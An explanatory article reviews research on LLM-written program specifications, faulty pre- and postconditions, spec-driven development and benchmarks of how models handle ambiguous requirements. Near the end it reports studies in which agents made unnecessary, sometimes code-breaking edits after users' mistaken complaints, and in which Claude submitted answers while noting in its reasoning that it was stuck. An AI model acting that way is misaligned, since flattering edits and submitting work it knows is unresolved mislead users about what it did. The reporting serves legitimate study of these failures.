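# How reliable are LLM-written specifications as inputs to code generation?

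## What is a specification, and how is code generated from one?

A program specification describes what a program must do, rather than how it does it. It can be written in ordinary prose or as a formal specification, which uses a logical or programming notation with a fixed meaning so that a machine can check a program against it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, now write both kinds of specification and then write code to meet them. If a specification is vague or wrong, code can meet it fully and still not do what was intended.

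### From requirement to verified code

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from requirement to specification to code to verification. The requirement is a plain-language statement of what the user wants. A person or a model translates it into a formal specification, and then a person or a model writes code to meet that specification. Finally, a program called a verifier checks whether the code meets the specification for all allowed inputs.

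Most verifiers need someone to supply proof annotations along with the code, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop) and intermediate assertions. From the specification, code and annotations, the verifier derives proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all hold if the code is correct. It then either certifies that every execution satisfies the specification or reports the obligations it could not prove (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026). A proof shows that all the obligations hold. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, leave most of the proof to an automatic solver. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, the human or model writes the proof in explicit steps and the software checks each one.

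The proof is often the longest part of a verified program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems with verified Rust solutions. The median solution has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof.

Models now perform every step after the requirement. Researchers call these steps SpecGen, CodeGen and ProofGen, as in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), and often score them separately. Proof was the weak point until recently. In May 2026 Xie and colleagues gave ten models a correct specification and correct code and asked only for the proof. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 13.82% of the problems at the first attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair guided by the verifier's error messages. Five months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible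 at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

As the later steps take less effort, more of the outcome depends on the specification, yet many experiments leave out the step of writing it. In its tests, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* gives the model a finished specification that it must return unchanged. This isolates skill at coding and proving, but a user who types a request into a coding agent has no finished specification. Qian and colleagues therefore test a "self-spec" setting, in which the model gets only the requirement and the function's signature, writes a specification, and must then write code that verifies against exactly that specification. A self-written specification is one written by the same model that must then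 satisfy it.

The steps can also run in another order. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, lets a model write code and specification independently, or infer the specification from finished code. Inferring it from code is risky because a description of what the code does will include its bugs. *VERINA*'s end-to-end test therefore requires a proof against a reference specification that experts have written or checked. Otherwise a model could write code and a specification that only restates it, which would make the proof trivial.

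Translating a bug report into a formal specification can require identifying a property that the report never mentions. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attached formal specifications to 500 real bug reports. One report, about the plotting library matplotlib, complains that an axis does not adjust to fit the whole histogram when the user picks the "step" drawing style. The matching specification requires the function to return the tight bounding box of a list of points, so that every point lies within the four limits and each limit touches at least one point. The report mentions neither points nor boxes. An agent had to work out that this property was the relevant one, and it could see the correct repair while doing so.

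### Forms of specification

A small search task makes the different forms easy to compare. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a teaching example. The requirement is roughly this: given a sorted array of integers and an integer k, find the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or return -1 if k does not occur. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1. The documentation of real libraries describes similar behavior. Viper's verification tutorial *Binary Search* starts from the documentation of a search function in the Go language, which returns the earliest position of the target in a sorted list.

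In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) arranges formal specifications along a spectrum from partial to complete. Tests, which pair an example input with its expected output, are at the partial end. "For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and 20, return 1" is a test. It has a fixed meaning and any programmer can read it, but it covers only one input, so a suite covers only as many inputs as it has tests.

Runtime assertions are conditions that the program checks as it runs. After each search, an assertion could check that the returned position holds k and that the position before it, if there is one, does not. If the search returns -1, the assertion could check that k is not in the array. Assertions cover every input the program receives, but they slow the program down and reveal an error only after it has happened. Tests and assertions both work in any mainstream language.

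Logical contracts express the same conditions in a notation with quantifiers such as "for all positions i". A verifier can check a program against them for every allowed input before the program runs. This gives a much stronger result than testing, but it requires a more demanding specification and usually a proof.

Domain-specific languages are at the far end. Each is a notation for one narrow family of programs, and a specification written in it is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code. In Lahiri's example, 3DGen, LLM agents translate the prose of internet standards into a language called 3D, and a verified compiler turns the result into a parser in C or Rust. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. Nobody writes the code separately, so a mistake in the 3D text ends up in the parser.

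Plain-language documents fall outside this spectrum. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise an agent's work around written requirements, which makes it easier to trace why a piece of code exists. Lahiri objects that no machine can check code against such a document.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A logical contract for a single function usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition defines which outputs are right for an allowed input. For the search task, with n as the length of the array, a correct contract is:

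```
precondition:   1 <= n <= 200000
                for all i < j:  arr[i] <= arr[j]

postcondition:  if pos = -1:   arr[i] != k for every i
                otherwise:     0 <= pos < n  and  arr[pos] = k
                               and  arr[i] != k for every i < pos
```

According to the official Dafny tutorial, a function's caller must make the precondition true. Whoever writes the function may assume the precondition and must in return make the postcondition true. The chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* in the Verus user guide illustrates this with a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by eight. Such a number cannot exceed 127, so the contract allows only inputs from -16 to 15. If verified code calls the function with 20, Verus reports an error. Verus erases all contracts before compiling the program, so nothing checks calls from unverified code.

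The triple {P} C {Q} usually means that if an input satisfies the precondition P and the code C terminates on it, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. *VerusEval* (2026) adopts this definition. Under it, code that loops forever satisfies any triple. Dafny prevents this by also proving termination, except for loops that the programmer exempts.

The contract does not specify a method, so a left-to-right scan of the array satisfies it, and so does a binary search, which halves the range at every step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, treat this independence from method as part of what a specification is. One of their examples sorts only the elements at every third position. Its specification names no sorting algorithm and has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the elements at every third position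 are in order, and all other elements stay where they were. Contracts for particular languages can include more. In C they often cover which memory the function may change, and in Java which exceptions it may raise.

### Four faulty contracts

Agarwal and colleagues break the search contract in four ways, each with a small change that a hurried reader could miss. The changes affect the generated program in quite different ways.

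The precondition that values be strictly increasing is too restrictive, because it excludes valid inputs such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Code that meets this specification need not handle arrays with repeated values correctly. For example, the binary search in the Dafny tutorial stops at the first match it finds. This satisfies the contract, because k occurs at most once in a strictly increasing array, so any match is the leftmost one. On [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], however, the search checks the middle element first and returns index 2, when the correct answer is 1. The verifier would reject this call from verified code, but an unverified caller would get the wrong index with no warning.

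**The precondition admits unsorted arrays.** It checks only the length, so the program must also give right answers on inputs that should never occur. A binary search that is correct for the real task no longer verifies. Given [3, 2, 3] and k = 2, it narrows the range to position 0, finds a 3 and returns -1, although 2 sits at position 1. JVerify's *Preconditions and postconditions*, the guide to a verifier for Java, describes the same dependence in a binary search that needed an added precondition before its postcondition could be proved. A code generator can still satisfy the faulty contract with a left-to-right scan, which is right on every valid input but may read 200,000 elements where a binary search reads about 18. In other tasks, no program can satisfy the faulty contract. For example, without its limits on the input, the multiply-by-eight function would have to fit 800 into an 8-bit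 number.

The postcondition is too restrictive because it accepts only positions at which k occurs. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 24, the correct answer is -1, but the postcondition rejects it and every other answer, since no position holds 24. No program can pass verification, not even a correct one, and a model that keeps rewriting its code in response to the verifier's errors can't fix the problem, because the fault is in the postcondition.

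**The postcondition accepts position 3.** It requires the returned position to hold k but not to be the leftmost one that does, so it is too permissive and wrong code can pass verification. The Dafny tutorial's binary search has almost exactly this contract, passes verification and returns 2 on the running example. That contract is correct for the tutorial's stated goal of finding the key anywhere in the array, but too weak when the leftmost position is required. Nothing in the code or the proof shows whether the contract matches the requirement. In a more extreme example from the tutorial, an absolute-value function's only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a function that always returns 0 verifies.

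A precondition that is too restrictive or a postcondition that is too permissive makes a specification easier to satisfy and lets incorrect code pass. In this example, the same incorrect binary search passes in both cases. A precondition that is too permissive or a postcondition that is too restrictive makes the specification harder to satisfy and rejects correct code. Ye and colleagues explain that when a precondition allows more inputs, the program must handle all of them, so fewer programs qualify.

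Faults that make verification easier are more dangerous to anyone who relies on the verifier than faults that make it harder. A contract that is too hard to meet produces an error message, although it is difficult to tell from the message whether the contract, the code or the proof is to blame, while a contract that is too easy lets verification succeed. Qian and colleagues warn that a specification which excludes valid inputs can make verification "artificially easy". The extreme case is a vacuous specification, which every program meets because no input satisfies its precondition or every output satisfies its postcondition. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a postcondition that is just the word "true".

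### Faithfulness

What the correct contract has and the four faulty ones lack is faithfulness: a faithful specification allows exactly the behaviour the requirement allows. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise by treating both as relations between inputs and outputs. Let I be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is a valid input under the requirement and y is a right output for it. Let F be the set of all pairs that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful when

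F = I.

A specification is too permissive if F contains pairs that are not in I, such as the running example's array and k = 20 paired with the answer 3. It is too restrictive if F omits pairs that are in I, such as the same array and k = 24 paired with the answer -1. A single specification can be both. The definition also assumes that every input the precondition allows has at least one acceptable output, and the contract that forbids -1 violates this assumption.

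The equation also shows how much a verifier can establish. If p(x) is the output of program p on input x, the user wants (x, p(x)) to lie in I for every valid x. A verifier that accepts the code as meeting its given specification guarantees that (x, p(x)) lies in F for every x the precondition allows. If F = I, these two conditions are the same, and the proof establishes what the user wanted. Otherwise, the proof is still correct but is about a different task.

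No verifier can check the equation, because the requirement is prose and I is not fully written down anywhere. Ma and colleagues state that it is impossible to guarantee that a specification matches the intent. Researchers instead estimate faithfulness, for example by testing a specification on inputs and outputs they already know to be valid or invalid.

Research papers use the words "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but some papers use them in the opposite sense from others. The table shows which word each paper uses for the two faults that let wrong code through. Each paper uses the other word for the reverse faults.

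| Source | Too permissive postcondition | Too restrictive precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | unsound | incomplete |
| Ye and colleagues | unsound | unsound |
| Xie and colleagues | incomplete | incomplete |
| *SpecRL* | incomplete | incomplete |

Papers define "sound" and "complete" specifications differently. Agarwal and colleagues base the terms on which inputs and outputs a specification accepts, and *VerusEval* follows the same convention. Ye and colleagues base them on which programs it accepts, which reverses the labels for preconditions. Lahiri, like Ma and colleagues, calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct code, and complete if it rejects incorrect code. For postconditions, this is the reverse of Agarwal's usage. A "soundness" score in one paper may therefore measure what another reports as "completeness". This text uses "too permissive" and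 "too restrictive" instead, and names the precondition or the postcondition wherever the difference matters.

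## How precise must a specification be for a machine to build from it?

Every specification leaves some details of the program undecided. A human programmer can ask the person who wrote it about them, or rely on knowledge of the business and of earlier projects. A code generator usually does neither and fills each gap with whatever its training makes likely.

Lahiri shows the difference with a one-line request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. One reading is to keep one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another is to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model replies with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each, and a reader can't tell from the code that there was a choice. If these are ticket numbers and a repeated number means a forgery, a colleague at the box office would know to throw out both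 copies, but the model has only the request to go on. Coding agents can ask questions, but according to *CONTRA* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, they often miss necessary ones when the model itself decides whether to ask.

Lahiri removes the ambiguity with a postcondition that requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4]. It still accepts [4, 3, 1], because it does not constrain order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], because it does not limit how often a number may appear in the result. The user may not care about the order, but would probably object to the second 1, since the purpose was to remove repeats.

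### How open choices add up

In a hypothetical example, a specification leaves 20 choices open, and the generator has a 90% chance of guessing what the user wanted for each one. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If each guess has a 99% chance of being right, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

Real choices are not independent, because whether a generator understands what a program is for affects several related choices at once. The first figure could therefore be anything from 0% to 90%, and the second anything from 80% to 99%. In the 90% case, an average of two of the 20 choices are still wrong, but these errors may be concentrated in a few programs. Repeated attempts at the same program are not independent either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that models often misread an incomplete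 task in the same way at every attempt.

The choices also don't all matter equally, since a wrong guess about who may delete records can do far more harm than one about the wording of an error message. The 90% may also be too high. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models reliably met about 41% of the requirements that a prompt left unstated, and that updating the model broke unstated requirements almost twice as often as stated ones. Those models are now old, and the requirements included matters of style, such as opening with a summary, so the 41% is only a rough guide to code.

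### The argument that a precise specification is code

Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* that a specification precise enough to yield a working program reliably ends up as code, or as English so structured that it might as well be code. Writing it demands the same precision as programming. Generating programs from specifications saves work only if specifying a program takes less work than building it, so in Gonzalez's view, adding enough detail to make the output reliable removes the saving.

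Gonzalez draws on *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in the late 1970s. Dijkstra was answering people who hoped to instruct computers in their native tongues and so leave more of the work to the machine. He objected that an interface does more than divide a fixed amount of work between two sides, because communicating across it is also work, and changing it can add to the load on both. Formal notation limits that work because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense. Dijkstra wrote that ordinary language, which has no such safeguard, makes it easy to produce statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the beginning, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way back to a formal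 system.

Gonzalez cites Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns a coding agent to every open task on a team's project board, as evidence that this is now happening. OpenAI published a specification of it, SPEC.md, and invited readers to have their own agents build the program from that file. Much of the specification resembles code. It lists the fields of each record with their types and gives a formula for the number of free agent slots. After a failure, the program must wait 10 seconds before retrying, and the wait doubles with each further failure, up to five minutes. One section repeats the configuration settings, with a note that the repetition is there to help a coding agent. Another gives the start-up routine in pseudocode. With this much detail, the specification is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own Elixir implementation.

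Gonzalez then tried it, asking Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The program had several bugs, which Claude fixed when Gonzalez pointed them out. It then ran without error messages but still did not work. Given a sample ticket that asked for a blank git repository, the agent kept running and made no progress. Gonzalez compares this with YAML, a common configuration file format. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and conformance tests, but most programs that read it still deviate from the specification.

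The Haskell build is one attempt, by one agent, in a language that agents see less often than Python or Java. It is also unclear whether the document lacked something or the agent failed to follow it. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex produced the Elixir version of Symphony in one go, and that it "succeeded in every language" when asked to build the program in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock do not explain how they judged success. They also used these builds to find ambiguities in the document and to simplify the system, so even in this favourable account, people learned from finished code what the specification had left unclear.

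Gonzalez also argues that writing a specification before coding is useful because it makes people think critically about a project while they are not yet in a hurry to finish it. A team that adopts specifications to deliver faster has a reason to skip that thinking. Gonzalez considers parts of Symphony's document to be AI-written filler, sentences that look like a specification but were written without any grasp of the whole.

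### The reply: a specification describes a set of programs

Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies to a comic strip that makes the same point as Gonzalez's essay. Wayne argues that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it, while code is one program in that set. If at least two programs satisfy a specification, the specification and the code are different things, however precise the specification is.

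Adding a constraint shrinks the set, which Wayne calls refinement. Write P(S) for the set of programs that satisfy a specification S, and U for the set of programs the user would be content with. Then:

```
T refines S        when   P(T) is contained in P(S)
S is sufficient    when   P(S) is contained in U
```

A sufficient specification needs no more detail, because the user would accept any program that meets it. Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a sufficient specification may exclude programs that the user would also have accepted.

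Wayne's example is a business person who wants a tool to convert miles to kilometres. The request leaves open the programming language, whether the tool is a web page or a phone app, and whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. Wayne concludes that the request was sufficient if the person is happy with whatever Claude Code produces. This does not quite follow from Wayne's own definition, because one acceptable program does not show that every program that fits the request is acceptable, and the next run may produce a different one.

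*The Spec-Code Gap* illustrates this narrowing with the specification "calculate the total price of an order", which leaves open whether discounts come before or after tax. For a $100 order with $10 off and 20% tax, the total is $108 if the discount comes first and $110 if the tax does. Adding "apply discounts before tax" rules out programs that apply tax first. Two more constraints, to round to the nearest cent and to keep shipping separate, leave only programs the customer would accept. There are still thousands of these, and nobody has to choose between them in advance.

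A formal specification can leave just as much open. Take sort_third, the task from Yang and colleagues of sorting only every third element of a list. In the notation of the search contract:

```
precondition:   none (any list of integers)

postcondition:  output is a rearrangement of input
                output[i] = input[i]      for every i not divisible by 3
                output[i] <= output[j]    for all i < j divisible by 3
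```

For the input [9, 1, 4, 3, 8, 2, 5], the only output that meets all three conditions is [3, 1, 4, 5, 8, 2, 9]. Each condition is necessary. Without the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, a program could put zeros at positions 0, 3 and 6. Without the requirement that the other elements stay in place, it could sort the whole list, and without the ordering condition it could return the input unchanged. The specification therefore determines the output but leaves open the algorithm, the data structures and the style of loop. Those choices don't matter to a user who only wants a correct list, but a user with a billion elements and little memory would have to add a constraint.

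Input conditions can also rule out the cases where two programs would differ, as in the search task when no value can repeat. The course notes for MIT's *6.005 — Software Construction* give a specification that requires the value to occur exactly once, so a search from the front and a search from the back both satisfy it. Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, argues that much of what people call ambiguity is useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less.

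Wayne's account refutes the claim that a precise specification has to be code, but it is a much weaker answer to Gonzalez's claim about how much work a specification takes. The sort_third specification takes 14 lines in Rocq, the proof assistant that Yang and colleagues use, while a Python program for the task takes about three. In VeriContest, the typical specification is about four fifths as long as the code. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often longer than the application and harder to write. Wayne does not promise that specifications will save work, and agrees that programmers will still have to write them, because attempts to get other people to write formal ones have failed.

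The definition of sufficiency requires the user to be content with any implementation "within reason", which excludes, in Wayne's example, a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates needs the same qualification, since only common sense rules out the answer [1, 1, 3, 4]. A language model will usually avoid such an answer, because the code it was trained on rarely does anything so odd. But a verifier checks only the postcondition, so it would certify a program that returned the extra 1.

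### Spec-driven development

Programmers have begun to test these positions at work. In spec-driven development, a developer and a coding agent write a specification in ordinary text files before the agent writes any code. Marc Brooker (2025) defends the practice against Dijkstra in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon makes Kiro, one of the main tools for spec-driven development.

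Brooker accepts that prose is ambiguous, and cites a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for getting computers to agree, that comes from the wording of a well-known paper. But he points out that people have always specified programs in prose. This works because programmers know the context and can ask questions, such as whether the customer wants the daily average as a mean or a median. Language models make the same back-and-forth possible with a computer. In his view, the specification develops through these rounds, whereas critics imagine a single step from a vague text to a perfect program and count every further round as a failure. Programmers can still use a formal notation where an exact answer matters for safety or legal reasons.

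In a later essay, *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker rejects the comparison with waterfall, the old practice of completing a design before coding begins. Few teams know all their requirements at the start, and one purpose of development is to discover them. In spec-driven development, people revise the specification and derive the code from it again, so the specification never has to be complete. This answers Gonzalez's objection about precision fairly well, provided that somebody notices what is wrong after each round. But Brooker concedes in the earlier essay that a wrong answer may not look wrong. He now thinks the greatest benefit of a good specification is that it lets agents work for long periods without a human in the inner loop, and the longer they do so, the more gaps they fill before anyone talks to them again.

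Birgitta Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three spec-driven development tools in September 2025 and found that the term covered different practices. In the loosest, which Böckeler calls spec-first, the specification guides one task and is not used afterwards. A spec-anchored project keeps the specification and updates it as the feature changes. In the strictest form, spec-as-source, people edit only the specification, not the code.

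Kiro leads the developer through three documents: requirements, design and tasks. When Böckeler asked it to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story was about handling edge cases "gracefully", but it didn't specify what the function should do in any particular case. The added text made the document longer but ruled out few possible programs.

GitHub's Spec Kit adds a "constitution", a file of principles for the whole project, and then moves through specification, plan and tasks. Böckeler used it to add a feature to an existing application. The tool researched the existing code and wrote notes on it, but the agent mistook the notes' descriptions of existing classes for new requirements and generated duplicates. More detail would not have prevented this, because the notes already contained the information and the agent misread its purpose. Böckeler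 also found the many files repetitive and would rather have reviewed code.

Tessl, then in private beta, came closest to spec-as-source. Each specification corresponded to one code file, which carried a comment telling people not to edit it. Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, but could make them more alike by making the specification more specific. On Wayne's account, this variation is harmless if every version is acceptable. It becomes a fault when the versions differ in something the user cares about, and comparing the code does not establish whether they do. Tessl's approach reminded Böckeler of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from diagrams and special notations, which never caught on because it imposed too much overhead and too many constraints. But its notations let tools check that a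 model was valid and complete, which tools cannot do for prose.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied many more projects in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewing 21 practitioners and examining 266 active public repositories. Using a language model to judge 1,000 specification documents from those repositories, they estimated that 77.6% described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Most of the documents were made with Spec Kit or OpenSpec, although the guidance for both tools is to leave implementation out. Three quarters of the documents with implementation details named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

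This seems to fit Gonzalez's prediction, though the interviews suggest a more mixed explanation. Some developers spelled out the method because they did not trust the agent to find a good one, and that need may shrink as models improve. Others supplied facts that no model could infer, such as the error codes of an internal system. Those facts are effectively requirements, since a program that gets them wrong will not work. The detail also has a drawback, because a specification that names classes goes out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before.

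The repositories offer less support for Brooker's picture of a constantly revised document. Of the specification files, 81.5% had only one recorded commit, or saved version. That figure overstates neglect, because the count restarts when a file moves to a new folder, and OpenSpec moves the record of every completed change. Still, many of the people Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed had seen specifications and code stop matching. If a specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes and the program now allows 60, a check can reveal the mismatch but not which number is right.

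Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, though they could not separate the effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit compared working from specifications with direct prompting and reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The clearest benefit came during drafting, when some developers read an agent's version of their request and saw what they had not yet decided.

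That benefit depends on someone reading the draft. Agents wrote most of the specifications in the study, and most users of the tools either read only parts of them or had other agents review them. A model-written specification can be very precise and still consist largely of guesses the model made to fill gaps. An agent that later codes from it will treat those guesses as instructions.

### When a missing detail matters

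The dispute therefore depends on whether the user cares about the details a specification leaves out. If not, Wayne is right that more precision would be wasted effort. In the illustration with 20 open choices, a user who cares about only five has a 59% chance of getting all five as intended, compared with 12% for a user who cares about all 20. Gonzalez's argument applies to programs like Symphony, where many small decisions have to fit together before anything works. Even there, few users would notice if the first retry came after 12 seconds instead of 10, but users might care a great deal about how much an agent may do without approval. Symphony's specification deliberately leaves that to each implementation and calls only for the builders to document their choice.

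The same omission from a specification can be harmless for one person and serious for another. A converter that counts 1.6 kilometres to the mile is good enough for a driver reading road signs. For a marathon of 26.2 miles, it gives 41.9 kilometres instead of 42.2, and a runner planning a race would want that 240-metre error corrected. Neither is likely to mention rounding, the driver because it doesn't matter and the runner because they didn't think of it, so the generator receives the same request from both.

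## What does a code generator do with an ambiguous or incomplete requirement?

LLMs often generate code directly from a plain-language requirement, without a formal specification. Any flaw in the requirement then carries over into the code unless the model detects it.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) defines three common flaws in requirements and illustrates them by adding them to clear programming tasks. An ambiguous requirement has more than one reading. "Find the missing number in a sorted array" becomes ambiguous when reworded as "look for gaps in a sequence", which could call for the number, its position, or a yes or no. An incomplete requirement omits something the program needs, such as the words "n smallest" in a request for the n smallest items in a dataset. A contradictory requirement makes demands that no program can meet together, such as finding the first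 duplicate in an array and returning the last one.

A requirement can also be wrong. Suppose someone asks for a converter that uses 1.906 kilometres per mile, having mistyped 1.609. The request is unambiguous, complete and consistent, so only a reader who knows the length of a mile would question it.

### Ambiguity in short functions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured the cost of ambiguity with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks that each ask for a single function. They took 164 of the tasks from HumanEval+ and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, two older benchmarks with clearer wording. Each task has four ambiguous versions, one for each kind of linguistic ambiguity:

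| Kind | Source of the ambiguity | Example | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | a word | keep the strings that contain a given pattern | exact text, or a pattern with wildcards |
| Syntactic | grammar | sort the list and return the unique elements in it | from the sorted list, or from the original |
| Semantic | a phrase | remove duplicate occurrences | keep one copy, or drop every repeated number |
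| Vagueness | a missing detail | return the product of the digits | all digits, or only the odd ones |

Vagueness here is the same flaw as omission. The semantic example is Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, which shows how easily that problem arises.

Language models wrote the ambiguous versions. One agent rewrote each requirement, another judged whether the result read naturally and could lead to different programs, and a third listed the possible readings. Experts then spent more than 246 hours checking all 1,312 versions of 328 tasks, but did not check the 3,904 versions of the other 976 tasks.

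The tests stayed the same, so a program counts as correct only if it meets the original requirement. A model that reads "the product of the digits" in the natural way and multiplies them all will fail, because the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. A human programmer would fail too. The scores therefore measure how often a guess matches the original intention, which is a stricter standard than whether the guess was reasonable.

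Yang, Hu and colleagues tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025, collecting five programs from each model for every requirement. On average, ambiguity lowered the share of correct programs by 7.22 percentage points, about 16% of the original score. Much of this drop came from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks whatever the kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Without GPT-4, the average loss in the published figures is about 4 points. Because GPT-4's loss was so similar across the four kinds of ambiguous wording, it may have another cause, such as how the GPT-4 runs were set up.

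Ambiguity also made each model's answers less consistent. The study's conflict rate is the share of pairs of programs for the same requirement that differ on at least one test. On the HumanEval+ tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder, from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 14% to 28% for GPT-4. Yang, Hu and colleagues advise developers to treat such disagreement as a warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a requirement is clear, because about 78% of Qwen's pairs still gave the same test results on ambiguous requirements. This fits Richter and Papadakis's finding that a model often repeats the same misreading. Comparing programs from different models helps little on hard tasks. On the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, they conflicted in 51% of pairs when the requirement was clear and 57% when it was ambiguous.

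The researchers also asked five of the models directly whether each requirement was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged 94% to 100% of the ambiguous versions, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. Each comparison appears to have used equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have done about as well. No model's precision (the share of flagged requirements that were ambiguous) exceeded 59%. Some of the requirements counted as wrongly flagged may in fact be ambiguous, since the original requirements also leave details open.

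Warning that a requirement is ambiguous is of little use if the model does not identify the problem. For syntactic ambiguity in the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 gave a warning without identifying the ambiguous words in 73% of cases. It identified the words in 8%, and in another 17% it also offered plausible readings or ways to clarify them. Models did better with semantic ambiguity, where DeepSeek-V3 offered readings or clarifications in 63% of cases on the same tasks.

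### Contradictions and errors

Larbi and colleagues found much larger losses. The best of their seven models, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 86% of the original HumanEval tasks, 61% of the incomplete versions, 56% of the ambiguous ones and 8.5% of the contradictory ones. Part of the difference from Orchid comes from their rougher rewriting of the tasks. For example, one "ambiguous" version replaces a request for the length of a string with a request to determine how much content a piece of text holds.

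The 8.5% is also hard to interpret because some contradictory versions ask for a different output, such as the length as text, while the tests still expect a number. A model that followed the new instruction therefore failed. When a requirement contradicts itself, the best response is to point out the conflict. Most of the models recognised contradictions more easily than the other flaws, probably because both halves of the conflict are in the text. This also makes contradictions well suited to automatic checks.

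Models are much more likely to report plain errors when told to look for them. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,800 problems with faulty premises. A third of the problems contained misleading comments or plausible but false hints, and the rest had information deleted. GPT-4.1 reported the fault in 23% of cases unprompted and in 81% when told to check for errors. For o4-mini, the figures were 12% and 71%. These rates do not count false alarms on sound problems, which Orchid suggests would be common.

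Users can also be wrong about code that already works. In the repository experiments of *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of users' mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Some of these edits broke working code.

### Asking or guessing in a whole repository

An agent in a repository can read the surrounding code and run it before deciding what a requirement means. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask questions when that is not enough. It has 150 repository tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five gaps where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague,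 which supplies the answer only if a question targets one of the gaps.

The table gives the results for the repository tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
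| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop in solved tasks exaggerates how often agents fail to resolve a gap. An agent must resolve every gap to solve a task, so if it had an independent 35% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four gaps in a task only 1.5% of the time. The last column is a better measure, and it shows that agents left about two thirds or more of the gaps unresolved. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that agents could not guess, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The experiment therefore shows that agents often fail to ask when they need to, but it doesn't measure how often their guesses are right in ordinary work.

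Many gaps appear only once work has begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A round of questions before coding would therefore miss most of the gaps. A model may also notice a problem and not ask about it. In 45% of the cases where the researchers found a mismatch between Claude's work and the task, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

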